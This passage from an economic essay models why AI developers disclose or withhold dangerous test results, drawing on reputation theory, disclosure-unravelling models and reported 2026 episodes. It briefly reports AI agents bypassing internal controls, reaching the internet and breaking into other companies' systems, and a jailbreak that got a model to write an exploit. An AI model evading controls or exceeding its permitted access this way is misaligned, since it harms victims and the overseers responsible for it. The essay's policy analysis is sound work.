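The historical part of the argument is much weaker. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts. They also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Towns and the Church offered courts too, and foreign merchants sometimes chose them. Exclusion did play a part, but the ruler was often the one threatening it. When Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way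 to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all merchants from Piacenza unless the victims received compensation.

The mathematics still shows that a record-keeper who cannot use force could sustain honest trade, but the fairs are poor evidence that one ever did this on that scale.

### Extortion

A director who can ruin reputations can also extort money from honest players by threatening to tell everyone they are cheats unless they pay. In Calvert's Theorem 4, the players resist this threat and the arrangement survives. Milgrom and colleagues explain the reasoning for the judge in their own model, using a version where the judge is bound to carry out the threat.

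Traders there expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand again at every later deal. A trader who gives in therefore has no honest profits to look forward to, and may as well cheat the current partner and leave. That brings in at most α − Q. A trader who refuses loses one deal and then returns to normal, with an income of 1 − Q per period. Refusing is better if

α − Q ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

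Because the judge expects a refusal, making the demand would only lose the judge the fee for a query. But traders have to be more patient for this protection against extortion to work. With α at 2 and Q at 0.01, the minimum δ rises from about 0.50 to 0.67.

The authors acknowledged that they had dealt with only one kind of corruption. They thought bribes from the guilty would be the hardest to prevent, because a trader with an unpaid judgment can share the profits of the next fraud with a judge who conceals the judgment.

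The people who send the reports can commit extortion too. In *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, Barron and Guo (2019) model an employer who deals with a series of workers, each of whom can send a public message about how the employer behaved. The messages are meant to make the employer pay for good work. But a worker can do no work and threaten to denounce the employer unless paid anyway. The threat is as effective as it would be from a worker who had earned the money, so workers have no reason to work, and effort is zero in every equilibrium.

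Some cooperation returns if there is public evidence of what the worker did, or if the worker and employer have a continuing relationship of their own. Imperfect evidence helps only partly. The problem doesn't arise with the law merchant, a judge who investigates each complaint and never gets it wrong. A record that only stores accusations would be far easier to abuse.

### From paired players to AI developers

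Frontier developers are few enough for Calvert's methods. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) collects scores for 34 leading models from only ten companies. With so few developers, Calvert's model gives little reason to prefer a director to having each developer report to all the others. There is even less reason if developers publish their reports, because one document reaches every rival at once, and publishing it takes no more work as the number of developers grows.

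A central recipient could save developers the work of checking one another. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) accepts that breaches are easier to observe when there are few companies, but argues that each agreement between them remains expensive. The companies must find partners, draw up terms without revealing secrets before they sign, and build a way to verify compliance. Ten developers form 45 pairs, so they would need up to 45 separate agreements, compared with ten if each dealt with a shared body.

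The industry has no such body yet. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum as a possible beginning, but very far from equivalent to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies founded after the accident at Three Mile Island.

A more serious difference is that developers do not meet in pairs. Calvert's players can defect against a cheat in one meeting and cooperate with an honest partner in the next. A developer that stops publishing to punish one rival also keeps its results from all the others and from the public. The holdout calculation, in which nine players isolate a tenth and keep cooperating with each other, therefore doesn't apply to disclosure if withholding is the only penalty.

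Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this kind of simultaneous competition. Two AI firms choose at every moment how fast to advance. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

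The firms can sustain "pacing", which means advancing together in step with the threshold, only if the risk is high enough. One way to sustain it is for both to hold back until either departs from the agreed path, and then for both to race forever. Racing also endangers the firm that carries out this threat, but the threat is credible where racing is the best response to a rival that races, which is true unless the risk is very high.

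A general race punishes the right firm when there are only two, but with ten it would also punish eight that had done nothing wrong. Developers could instead penalize a single company by excluding it from some other form of cooperation, such as sharing information about security threats.

Calvert's 1998 paper offers some support for linking dealings in this way. Suppose two players have a one in nine chance of playing one game in each period and, if it doesn't come up, a one in nine chance of playing another with the same payoffs. If δ is 0.9, the effective discount factors are 0.50 and 0.47, both below the 0.6 that making amends requires. If a breach in either game brings punishment in both, the effective factor is 0.65, and the players can sustain cooperation in both. Developers that deal with one another in several ways may be able to sustain a norm that they could not sustain if they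 dealt with one another only over disclosure.

Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens when a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, because the rival's newest models are still internal. At low risk, pacing fails however short the delay, and at high risk it survives any delay. At intermediate risk, it survives only if the delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. The timing of reports could therefore matter a good deal at intermediate risk. If rivals first learn about a model from a system card published on release day, its developer may already have been using it for months.

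The most important difference is that a developer reports on itself. Calvert's players report on partners whose actions they saw, and the law merchant hears from victims, who know they were cheated and can win damages. If a developer tests a model carelessly or leaves out a bad result, its own staff may be the only witnesses, and the people put at risk will probably never know.

Reed and colleagues compared three companies' model reports with the STREAM standard, and the results show how much discretion developers have over what they disclose. All three companies included several of the recommended details, but they reported many inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports. Readers can see these gaps but cannot tell whether they hide anything.

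Theorems 2 and 3 are about passing on knowledge that someone other than the offender already has. With disclosure, someone must first acquire that knowledge. An outside laboratory can do this by testing the released model, for instance, as SecureBio did with o3. Even then, the evidence will be less certain than what Calvert's players observe directly.

A developer that can report only on its own models cannot blackmail a rival by threatening a false accusation. The central body that receives the reports, however, could have more power to blackmail than Calvert's director. The director can only threaten to lie about a player's conduct, while a body holding unpublished test results could threaten to reveal damaging facts. The fear of losing fees, which keeps the law merchant honest, would not restrain a government institute with its own budget.

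The idea of making amends applies more easily to AI developers. A developer that missed a deadline could recover its standing by publishing the report late and accepting an outside check. The other developers would need to agree on what restores a company's standing, and reporting late would have to leave a developer worse off than reporting on time, or every developer would report late.

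## What a developer gains and loses by disclosing

A developer with an alarming test result has a dangerous model whether or not it publishes the result. Customers, rivals and officials may react to the model, the disclosure, or both, but only their reaction to the disclosure counts towards the compliance advantage, A(k).

Take the risk that a government suspends the model. Let S be the cost of a suspension, p₁ the chance of one if the developer discloses, and p₀ the chance if it does not. The expected cost of disclosing is then

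(p₁ − p₀) × S.

If a developer loses 100 when its model is suspended, and the chance of suspension is 30 per cent with disclosure and 25 per cent without, disclosing adds 5 to its expected loss. A company that published a result and then had its model suspended might well feel that disclosing had caused the full loss of 100.

The other payoffs need the same subtraction. The possible gains from disclosing are trust, influence over future rules, publicity, and a share of the benefit that everyone gets from better evidence. The possible losses are delay, help to rivals and attackers, legal exposure, and government intervention. Most of the evidence comes from three episodes in 2026, none of which allows a comparison between two similar developers of which only one disclosed. The sizes of these payoffs are therefore largely guesswork, though it is often clear whether each is a gain or a loss.

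### The gains, and the launch of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than nearly any human. It published a system card but kept the model off general sale. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important systems, so that they could look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay.

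Customers should be readier to buy from a developer if its candour earns their trust, but the growth in demand for Mythos doesn't show that this happened. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations. But a bank that wants its software checked has reason to want the best tool available, even from a company it doesn't much trust. Investors' reasons are no clearer. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that they valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, but they were paying for its technology as well as its reputation. Some people surely prefer to work for an employer that publishes bad news, but the episode doesn't show how many.

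The evidence for influence is better. On 20 March the White House published a plan that left AI companies largely free of regulation. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* describes how quickly the mood changed. Three days after the Mythos announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in finance leaders to discuss the danger to banks. A week later Bessent and the White House chief of staff met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At the time, the Pentagon was treating the company as a "supply chain risk" because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. One official, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), complained that Anthropic was successfully using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government".

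Anthropic says it then worked closely with officials as they developed the approach behind an executive order on AI security, which the president issued on 2 June. Besides Mythos, GZERO Media mentions voters' fears about jobs and anger at data centres as pressures on officials. Anthropic's influence did not bring it lenient treatment. Several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* say officials made it clear to Anthropic that its next release would be the first test of the new order.

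Publicity is hard to classify because in this case the dangerous result also advertised the model. The gain depends heavily on which danger the developer reports. Companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in their code, but a high score for planning the release of a pathogen would attract few buyers.

Some observers thought the main purpose of the announcement was publicity. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus wrote "I feel that we were played" and judged the model only incrementally better than its predecessors. *Against credulous AI hype* disputes the podcaster Rob Wiblin's argument that Anthropic was giving up enormous revenue by holding the model back. On the sceptical view, Anthropic may have been building excitement for a product that was not ready. Both accounts could be true, because a company can lose sales at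 first by restricting a model and later gain customers from the attention.

Outsiders could at least check the claims. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better at finding them. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but Anthropic's free credits had also paid for a lot of extra searching. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

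Epoch AI's check also illustrates the shared benefit of disclosure. Epoch AI drew the scores for one benchmark from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, and no single company's report would have been enough to establish a trend. Developers also use one another's reports. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes researchers at AI companies reading other companies' system cards and risk reports to learn how those companies handle practical problems such as monitoring.

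This benefit adds much less to A(k) than its size suggests. Suppose each report is worth v to every developer, including the one that wrote it. When k others disclose, a developer receives (k + 1)v if it also discloses and kv if it does not. Disclosing therefore adds v to its payoff, however many others disclose. With ten developers, each report is worth 10v to the industry but only v to the developer that wrote it. That developer's share may be even less than v, since it already knows its results and gains only from the criticism and better standards that follow.

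### Delay, rivals and attackers

Publishing a danger puts pressure on the developer to address it before release, which takes time. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5, a version of a similar model with safeguards strong enough for general use. In the last month Anthropic doubled the number of people working on those safeguards. The capability itself caused most of this delay, because a company that took the danger seriously would have wanted the safeguards even if it had told nobody. A less careful company might have released sooner if it had not disclosed the danger, so disclosure would delay its release much more.

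*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a developer's choice of when to release an AI that can hack. The developer first decides when a defender and an attacker each get access. The two then race over a set of software flaws. The defender must find each flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. The attacker need only find the flaw and write an exploit, or take apart a shipped patch to see what it fixes. Each attempt at a step succeeds with a probability that depends on which AI model that side has.

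Releasing the new model to the attacker and defender at once gives neither a head start, so the attacker keeps the advantage of a shorter path. Withholding it from both also preserves that advantage. The defender does better with early access, while the attacker still has the previous generation. Landolt and colleagues found that giving some early access was also the developer's best choice across the range of capabilities they tried. Mozilla, for instance, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public had the model.

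The result depends partly on the assumption that the developer values protecting other people's software. In the model, its payoff is the defender's welfare minus the loss from delay. A developer that gained nothing from that protection would only lose from the delay. Early access also doesn't require disclosure, since a company could quietly let selected defenders use a model and publish nothing about it.

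The risk of helping attackers depends on how much detail a report contains. An attacker can learn from a score which model to look for, but can use a description of an unpatched flaw the same day. In April, Anthropic addressed this risk by publishing a cryptographic hash of the details of many flaws and promising to release the details once there was a fix. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but anyone who later sees the document can confirm that it produces the same code. A match proves that Anthropic had those findings in April, but not that they were all it had.

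Even waiting for a patch gives less protection than it used to. Landolt and colleagues note that turning a patch into a working exploit now takes hours rather than days or weeks. Restricting access to the model did not fully work either. Outsiders gained access to Mythos in April using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). There is no sign that the publicity led them to it, though a model famous for hacking is an obvious target.

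To some extent, the details that help a developer's rivals are the same ones that produce the common benefit. If a report explains how a company monitors its models, competitors can use the explanation to become safer, and they save the expense of working out the method themselves. Developers therefore leave such details out, and Cotra finds that published reports rarely go deep enough for researchers at other companies to make full use of them.

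### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, for everyone, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either version, wherever they lived. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

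Anthropic had not disclosed the finding that led to the order, so the order is hard to read as punishment for the company's openness about what its models could do. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details and said it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic later confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with senior officials the day before the order, according to media reports collected by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model.

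The two sides disagree about nearly everything else. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. One blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. People close to Anthropic deny any refusal and say officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the model down without providing details of the threat. The old quarrel with the Pentagon may also have mattered, though Sacks denied it.

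On either account, the immediate cause was a third party's discovery, followed by an argument about how Anthropic reacted, so the case is weak evidence that governments punish disclosure.

Anthropic's earlier openness may still have made things worse, in two ways. Sacks pointed out that the company had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, which made it hard to argue that a bypass was minor. Anthropic had also said at launch that no model could be made completely jailbreak-proof. It presented this as a frank warning, but an official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) took it as an admission of fault, complaining that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Both effects would increase p₁ relative to p₀, but nobody can say by how much, because officials already knew a good deal about the model from working with Anthropic before its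 release.

Government intervention does not seem to require public alarm. OpenAI had privately briefed officials on GPT-5.6 when they asked it to limit the models to vetted partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes this request alongside the order against Anthropic. This makes the models' capability, rather than public alarm, the more likely explanation in both cases, although it also means that both companies had kept the government informed.

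The order hurt Anthropic. Its customers lost the model for more than two weeks, and the new filter Anthropic trained to block Amazon's technique also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had already required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which it said carried "real costs", but that requirement was meant to catch misuse and would have been the same without any publication.

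According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in the settlement to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had warned that the order could make developers less open with the government. Anthropic instead agreed to disclose more, at least on paper, but it was negotiating to get its main product back, so its case is a poor guide to what other developers will volunteer.

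### The Hugging Face disclosures

In July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic later reported that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. At the end of September, according to California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. American lawmakers have been debating stronger controls on AI since OpenAI's announcement in July, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

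Staying silent would have carried a real risk of investigation too, although a developer's lawyer could easily conclude from this sequence that it is safer to say nothing. In each case another company had suffered a break-in and might have discovered the intruder, traced it and gone public. Outside researchers have since identified further incidents that they link to OpenAI's agents. An investigation that begins with a victim's complaint would probably also go worse for a company that had kept quiet.

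Concealment also carries a legal risk. Merken and Scarcella note that the US Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that misrepresented its product's safety by hiding known dangers. Publishing gives opponents a dated record of what the company knew, but a subpoena can obtain the same facts from internal documents. Disclosure therefore often makes an investigation earlier and more certain, but avoids the extra liability for having hidden something.

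Incident reports are a poor substitute for evidence about evaluations. An incident has a victim and may involve a breach of the law, whereas an evaluation result describes what a model managed to do under test conditions, usually without harming anyone. Merken and Scarcella observe that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty under American law to make it public. Outsiders are also much less likely to discover an unpublished test score than a break-in. Silence is therefore more attractive for evaluations than for incidents, even if publishing an evaluation draws a milder response.

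Both companies also slowed some of their training after the incidents to improve safety. The incidents caused that delay, not the disclosure, since a company that told nobody would still have had models it could not control.

### Who receives the report

A developer's gains and losses from disclosing a result depend on who sees it. The entries below are judgements of how large each effect is likely to be for a developer that reports to only one audience.

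| | The public | A government | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and publicity | High | Low, unless officials vouch for the developer | Low |
| Influence over rules | Moderate, through public opinion | High | Moderate, through shared standards |
| Common benefit | High | Low, unless officials pass findings on | Moderate |
| Help to attackers | High if details are included | Low, barring leaks | Low, barring leaks |
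| Help to rivals | High | Low | High |
| Risk of delay or intervention | Moderate | High | Low |

Reporting only to a government protects a developer's secrets but can hurt it commercially. The developer informs the one audience that can stop its product, and forgoes most of the trust and publicity that might have made up for that risk. It may still report privately to gain influence, or because officials would find out anyway. An administration official said in June that any future model above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release, so a developer may have to report privately to sell such a model at all.

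Reporting to other developers carries little risk of intervention but helps rivals a great deal. The June episode offers one example of a narrower exchange, in which Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It is based on how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Companies can share a severity score without sharing the technique. If such a scale had existed on 12 June, Anthropic and the government might still have disagreed about Amazon's finding, but the question between them would have been more definite.

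### Leaders, followers and publishers of open weights

Several of these payoffs depend on how a developer's model compares with its rivals'. The leader can announce an ability nobody has seen before, which draws attention from customers and officials. The same official told Axios that the government did not consider other models then on the market an equal threat, because they fell below Mythos's level. Intervention is a real risk for a leader above that level, but a follower below it faces hardly any, whether or not it discloses.

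A follower's result is also less alarming because it is less new. The follower can report that its model matches models that others have offered for months. Anthropic used this argument in June when it named rivals' models that could reproduce Amazon's findings. The follower therefore loses little by disclosing, but it also gains little publicity and adds less to public knowledge. It may learn more from the leader's report than the leader learns from the follower's.

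These positions don't last. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically on security tasks, and that its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Other developers are training for the same things, so a follower will probably develop similar hacking skill before long without aiming to, and by then it may also have crossed the government's line.

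The gains and losses are different for developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. Anyone can download such a model, run it privately and train away its refusals. After release the developer can't limit the model to trusted partners, add a filter to every copy or take it back. A report that the model is dangerous therefore gives attackers information they can use directly, and a government that wants to intervene has to do so before the weights are published.

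Timing matters more for these developers than for others. Disclosing a bad result before release could prevent the release. They have much less to lose by disclosing afterwards, because outsiders can then run the tests themselves, leaving little to conceal, and a government can no longer stop much. They therefore have an incentive to report late, when the report is least useful. They may also earn less from publicity than a company that charges for every use, unless they sell a hosted version alongside the free one.

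### Public or confidential evidence

Cotra, who helped METR investigate the Hugging Face incident, makes the fullest case for public evidence in an essay on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Cotra argues that companies' current claims about this risk are too vague to verify, so auditors can't do much good until somebody produces more concrete evidence and publishes as much of it as possible.

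Cotra expects three benefits from publication. The first is common knowledge among developers, who need enough detail to try one another's safety methods on their own systems. Cotra says that people have tried to exchange this detail privately and found it very difficult, partly for legal reasons. Publication also brings in scientists who do not work for an AI company. They would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else but stand to gain less from speed, and might weigh the two differently. Finally, publication exposes evaluators to criticism, because readers who see only an outside evaluator's verdict cannot tell whether the investigation was careful or just friendly to the developer.

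Cotra does not demand that everything be public. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face investigation but withheld its prompts and code, and Cotra accepts that companies will need to remove some trade secrets. The aim is for readers to have to trust only an evaluator's honesty, not its judgement.

The argument for confidentiality is strongest when the evidence is itself dangerous. A detailed account of how a model planned a pathogen's release could serve as instructions. Developers also become more tempted to test less rigorously the more a bad score would hurt them in public. Testers may look harder for dangerous capabilities if they know that only a few officials will see the results. This advantage disappears if those officials respond to bad results by blocking the product, which was Murphy's worry.

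Confidential dealings also leave a developer with less protection when they go wrong. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5, while an official said the company had taken "the wrong fork" at every turn. There was no public record of what the company and the government had told each other. Anthropic reports that the government's own AI testing centre found the company's safeguards extraordinarily strong. That finding would have helped the company more if the centre had published it before the order.

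The two positions conflict only to the extent that readers need dangerous details to assess a result. For loss of control, developers can usually give readers what they need without revealing anything dangerous, since knowing how a company monitors its models is of little use to a terrorist. The main objection to publishing those results is commercial. Details about hacking often need to stay secret only until the flaw is fixed. Anthropic could describe a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in April because the maintainers had already fixed it. Biology is harder because nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen the way Mozilla patches Firefox. Some details will therefore stay dangerous for years, and the public will have to rely on the word of whichever outside organization has seen them.

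## What outsiders infer when a developer stays silent

When a developer withholds a test result, outsiders can still draw inferences from its silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, buyers' suspicion of silence is enough to make sellers disclose nearly everything they know. If those conditions held for AI developers, A(k) would be positive for nearly all of them without any law, promise or retaliation by rivals.

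### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may keep quiet but cannot lie. Suppose the label promises at least six apples. A seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven, so buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

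Suppose a developer's tests measure its model's safety on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and the developer wants outsiders to believe the level is as high as possible. If every developer stayed silent, outsiders would assume each model was average, at 0.5, so developers above 0.5 would publish their results. The developers still silent would then average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. This would continue until every developer above 0 had a reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

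It depends on five premises:

1. Outsiders can check what a developer reports, so it gains nothing by lying.
2. Publishing costs nothing.
3. Outsiders know that the developer has results.
4. Outsiders work out what silence implies.
5. Everyone agrees which results are better.

The argument does not depend on competition or on any past or future dealings between seller and buyer, so it would apply even to a developer with no close rival.

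Reports are already hard to check. Grossman points out that anyone can weigh a diamond, but a patient can't verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A score on a named test, with the elicitation described, is a little like the diamond's weight, while "our model is safe" is more like the doctor's claim.

Grossman suggests that sellers who cannot prove quality can signal it with a warranty. A carmaker, for example, can promise to pay if a car breaks down, and buyers will suspect a carmaker that offers less than full cover. A developer could likewise accept liability for harm its model causes, but the promise would be worth little for the worst harms, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

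Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and notes that it assumes the buyer can, in effect, verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Few readers of a system card can absorb every test in it, so developers would probably still report results somewhat selectively even if every reader were suspicious.

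### When publishing is costly

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure, c. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out a simple version in which a firm discloses only above some cutoff, t. With safety equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, silent developers average t/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff earns the same either way, so

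t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If publishing costs 0.1, the 20 per cent of developers with the worst results stay silent. Outsiders estimate a silent developer's result at 0.1 rather than 0, because some silent developers have tolerable results and are only avoiding the cost. If publishing costs 0.5 or more, no developer publishes.

Smith mentions the common criticism that in this model disclosure costs the same whatever the firm has to report. For AI developers the cost probably rises with the danger, since an alarming result is more likely to delay a release or lead the government to intervene. Suppose the cost is 0.2 × (1 − x) for a developer at safety level x. The average cost across all developers is still 0.1, but the cutoff below which they stay silent rises from 0.20 to about 0.29.

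*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) reports Verrecchia's finding that a firm's cutoff for disclosing information falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding it then does the firm more harm. More rigorous tests could therefore make it harder for a developer to stay silent, provided outsiders know it has run them.

In this model, disclosure raises outsiders' opinion of some developers and lowers their opinion of others, but the average stays the same. Developers as a group therefore bear the costs of disclosure and gain nothing. Smith observes that a firm would rather commit in advance never to disclose. This is a reason to expect developers to resist a strict disclosure norm, unless disclosure raises trust in the whole industry, as assumed in the first two-developer table.

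### When outsiders do not know whether results exist

A company may stay silent because it has no information to disclose. Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would not affect future earnings. One of Dye's answers is that investors are unsure whether the managers have any information. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this point in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Because investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or hiding bad news, only some managers disclose.

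Let p be the probability that a developer has results, and suppose that one without results cannot prove it. Publishing is free again. Developers with results below a cutoff t stay silent, and so do all those without results. Outsiders who meet silence must therefore average over two groups:

- developers without results, who make up 1 − p of the total and whose models have an average safety of ½;
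- developers hiding results, who make up pt of the total and whose models have an average safety of t/2.

Their estimate of a silent developer's safety is

[(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

A developer at the cutoff gets t if it publishes and this estimate if it does not. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

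The share of all developers that stay silent, (1 − p) + pt, simplifies to √(1 − p).

| Chance that a developer has results (p) | Cutoff (t) | Share of developers silent | Share of silent developers hiding results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Slight doubt about whether a developer has results can make silence worthwhile for a much larger share of developers. When outsiders are 99 per cent sure that a developer has results, about 9 per cent of those with results still do better by hiding them. Reducing that share to 1 per cent would require p, the probability outsiders assign to the developer having results, to be about 0.9999. Publishing costs make silence more common still. With p at 0.9 and a cost of 0.1, the cutoff for staying silent is 0.35, compared with 0.24 from doubt alone and 0.20 from cost alone.

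Outsiders can be fairly confident that a large developer runs some dangerous-capability evaluations before a release, but much less confident that it ran any particular one. They can't tell from a system card that reports biology benchmarks whether the company also ran a trial with novices, or repeated a hacking test with twenty times the computing power. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders may not even know that there is a model to test. The relevant p, the probability outsiders assign to the developer having a result, must therefore be estimated separately for each result. It can be low for the result that matters most, even if the company has a good general reputation for testing.

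Smith suggests that costs better explain silence when managers obviously have the information, and that Dye's model suits cases such as drug trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders cannot predict. Dangerous-capability evaluations seem to fit both descriptions, because outsiders expect results around a release but don't know what a company learned between releases.

Jung and Kwon also noticed that a later disclosure can reveal an earlier silence. If investors learn bad news independently and managers respond by publishing figures that are less bad than investors feared, the managers must have had those figures already. An AI developer might likewise release an old, mediocre test result after an incident at another company made the public expect something worse. The result would reassure people about the model, but it would also show that the developer had been withholding it.

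### When outsiders are too trusting

Readers are often less sceptical of silence than the unravelling argument assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more for a higher guess, and the receiver earned more for a closer one. If unravelling worked fully, every sender with 2 or more would reveal the number, and a receiver who saw nothing would guess 1.

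In practice, senders revealed the favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were accurate on average. If a receiver takes silence to mean an average number and guesses 3, for example, the sender gains by hiding a 1 or a 2.

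The receivers were too credulous when they did not get repeated feedback. A regulator or insurer that deals with many developers may learn over time what developers tend to conceal by staying silent. Most customers and voters won't, because nobody tells them afterwards what an unpublished test found.

A small trusting minority is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose that a share s of outsiders put every silent developer at 0.5 while the rest reason correctly, and that every developer has results and can publish them free. A developer at the cutoff then satisfies

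t = s × ½ + (1 − s) × t/2, which gives t = s/(1 + s).

If one outsider in five is trusting, the developers in the bottom sixth stay silent.

Some people have not thought of the danger at all. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, study a monopolist whose product may have an adverse effect that only some consumers know about. The firm is less likely to disclose when more consumers are unaware, because disclosure would alert them. It discloses more if it can target consumers who already know to ask. Confidential reporting to a security institute is similar, since the developer can answer experts' questions without alarming anyone else. It may therefore increase disclosure while leaving the public no better informed.

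### Good news for customers, bad news for regulators

Unravelling also requires everyone to rank results in the same order, but people often rank results on dangerous capabilities differently. A high score on a hacking test can attract customers who want to find flaws in their own software, but it can also lead a government that fears attacks to intervene.

Smith's lecture describes a similar problem, which Alfred Wagenhofer analysed in 1990. A firm wants to report good news to investors, but the better the news, the more likely another party is to do something that harms it. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only moderate results.

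Suppose that a model's hacking ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, that customers pay a developer according to the ability they expect, and that the government imposes a loss of 0.6 if it expects an ability above 0.8. Every developer has results, publishing is free, and everyone reasons correctly. In one equilibrium, developers publish only if their results lie between about 0.43 and 0.8. The silent developers therefore include some with unimpressive models and others avoiding the government's penalty. A developer at 0.9 would earn 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 by publishing, but earns 0.43 by staying silent, because that is the average ability of all silent developers' models.

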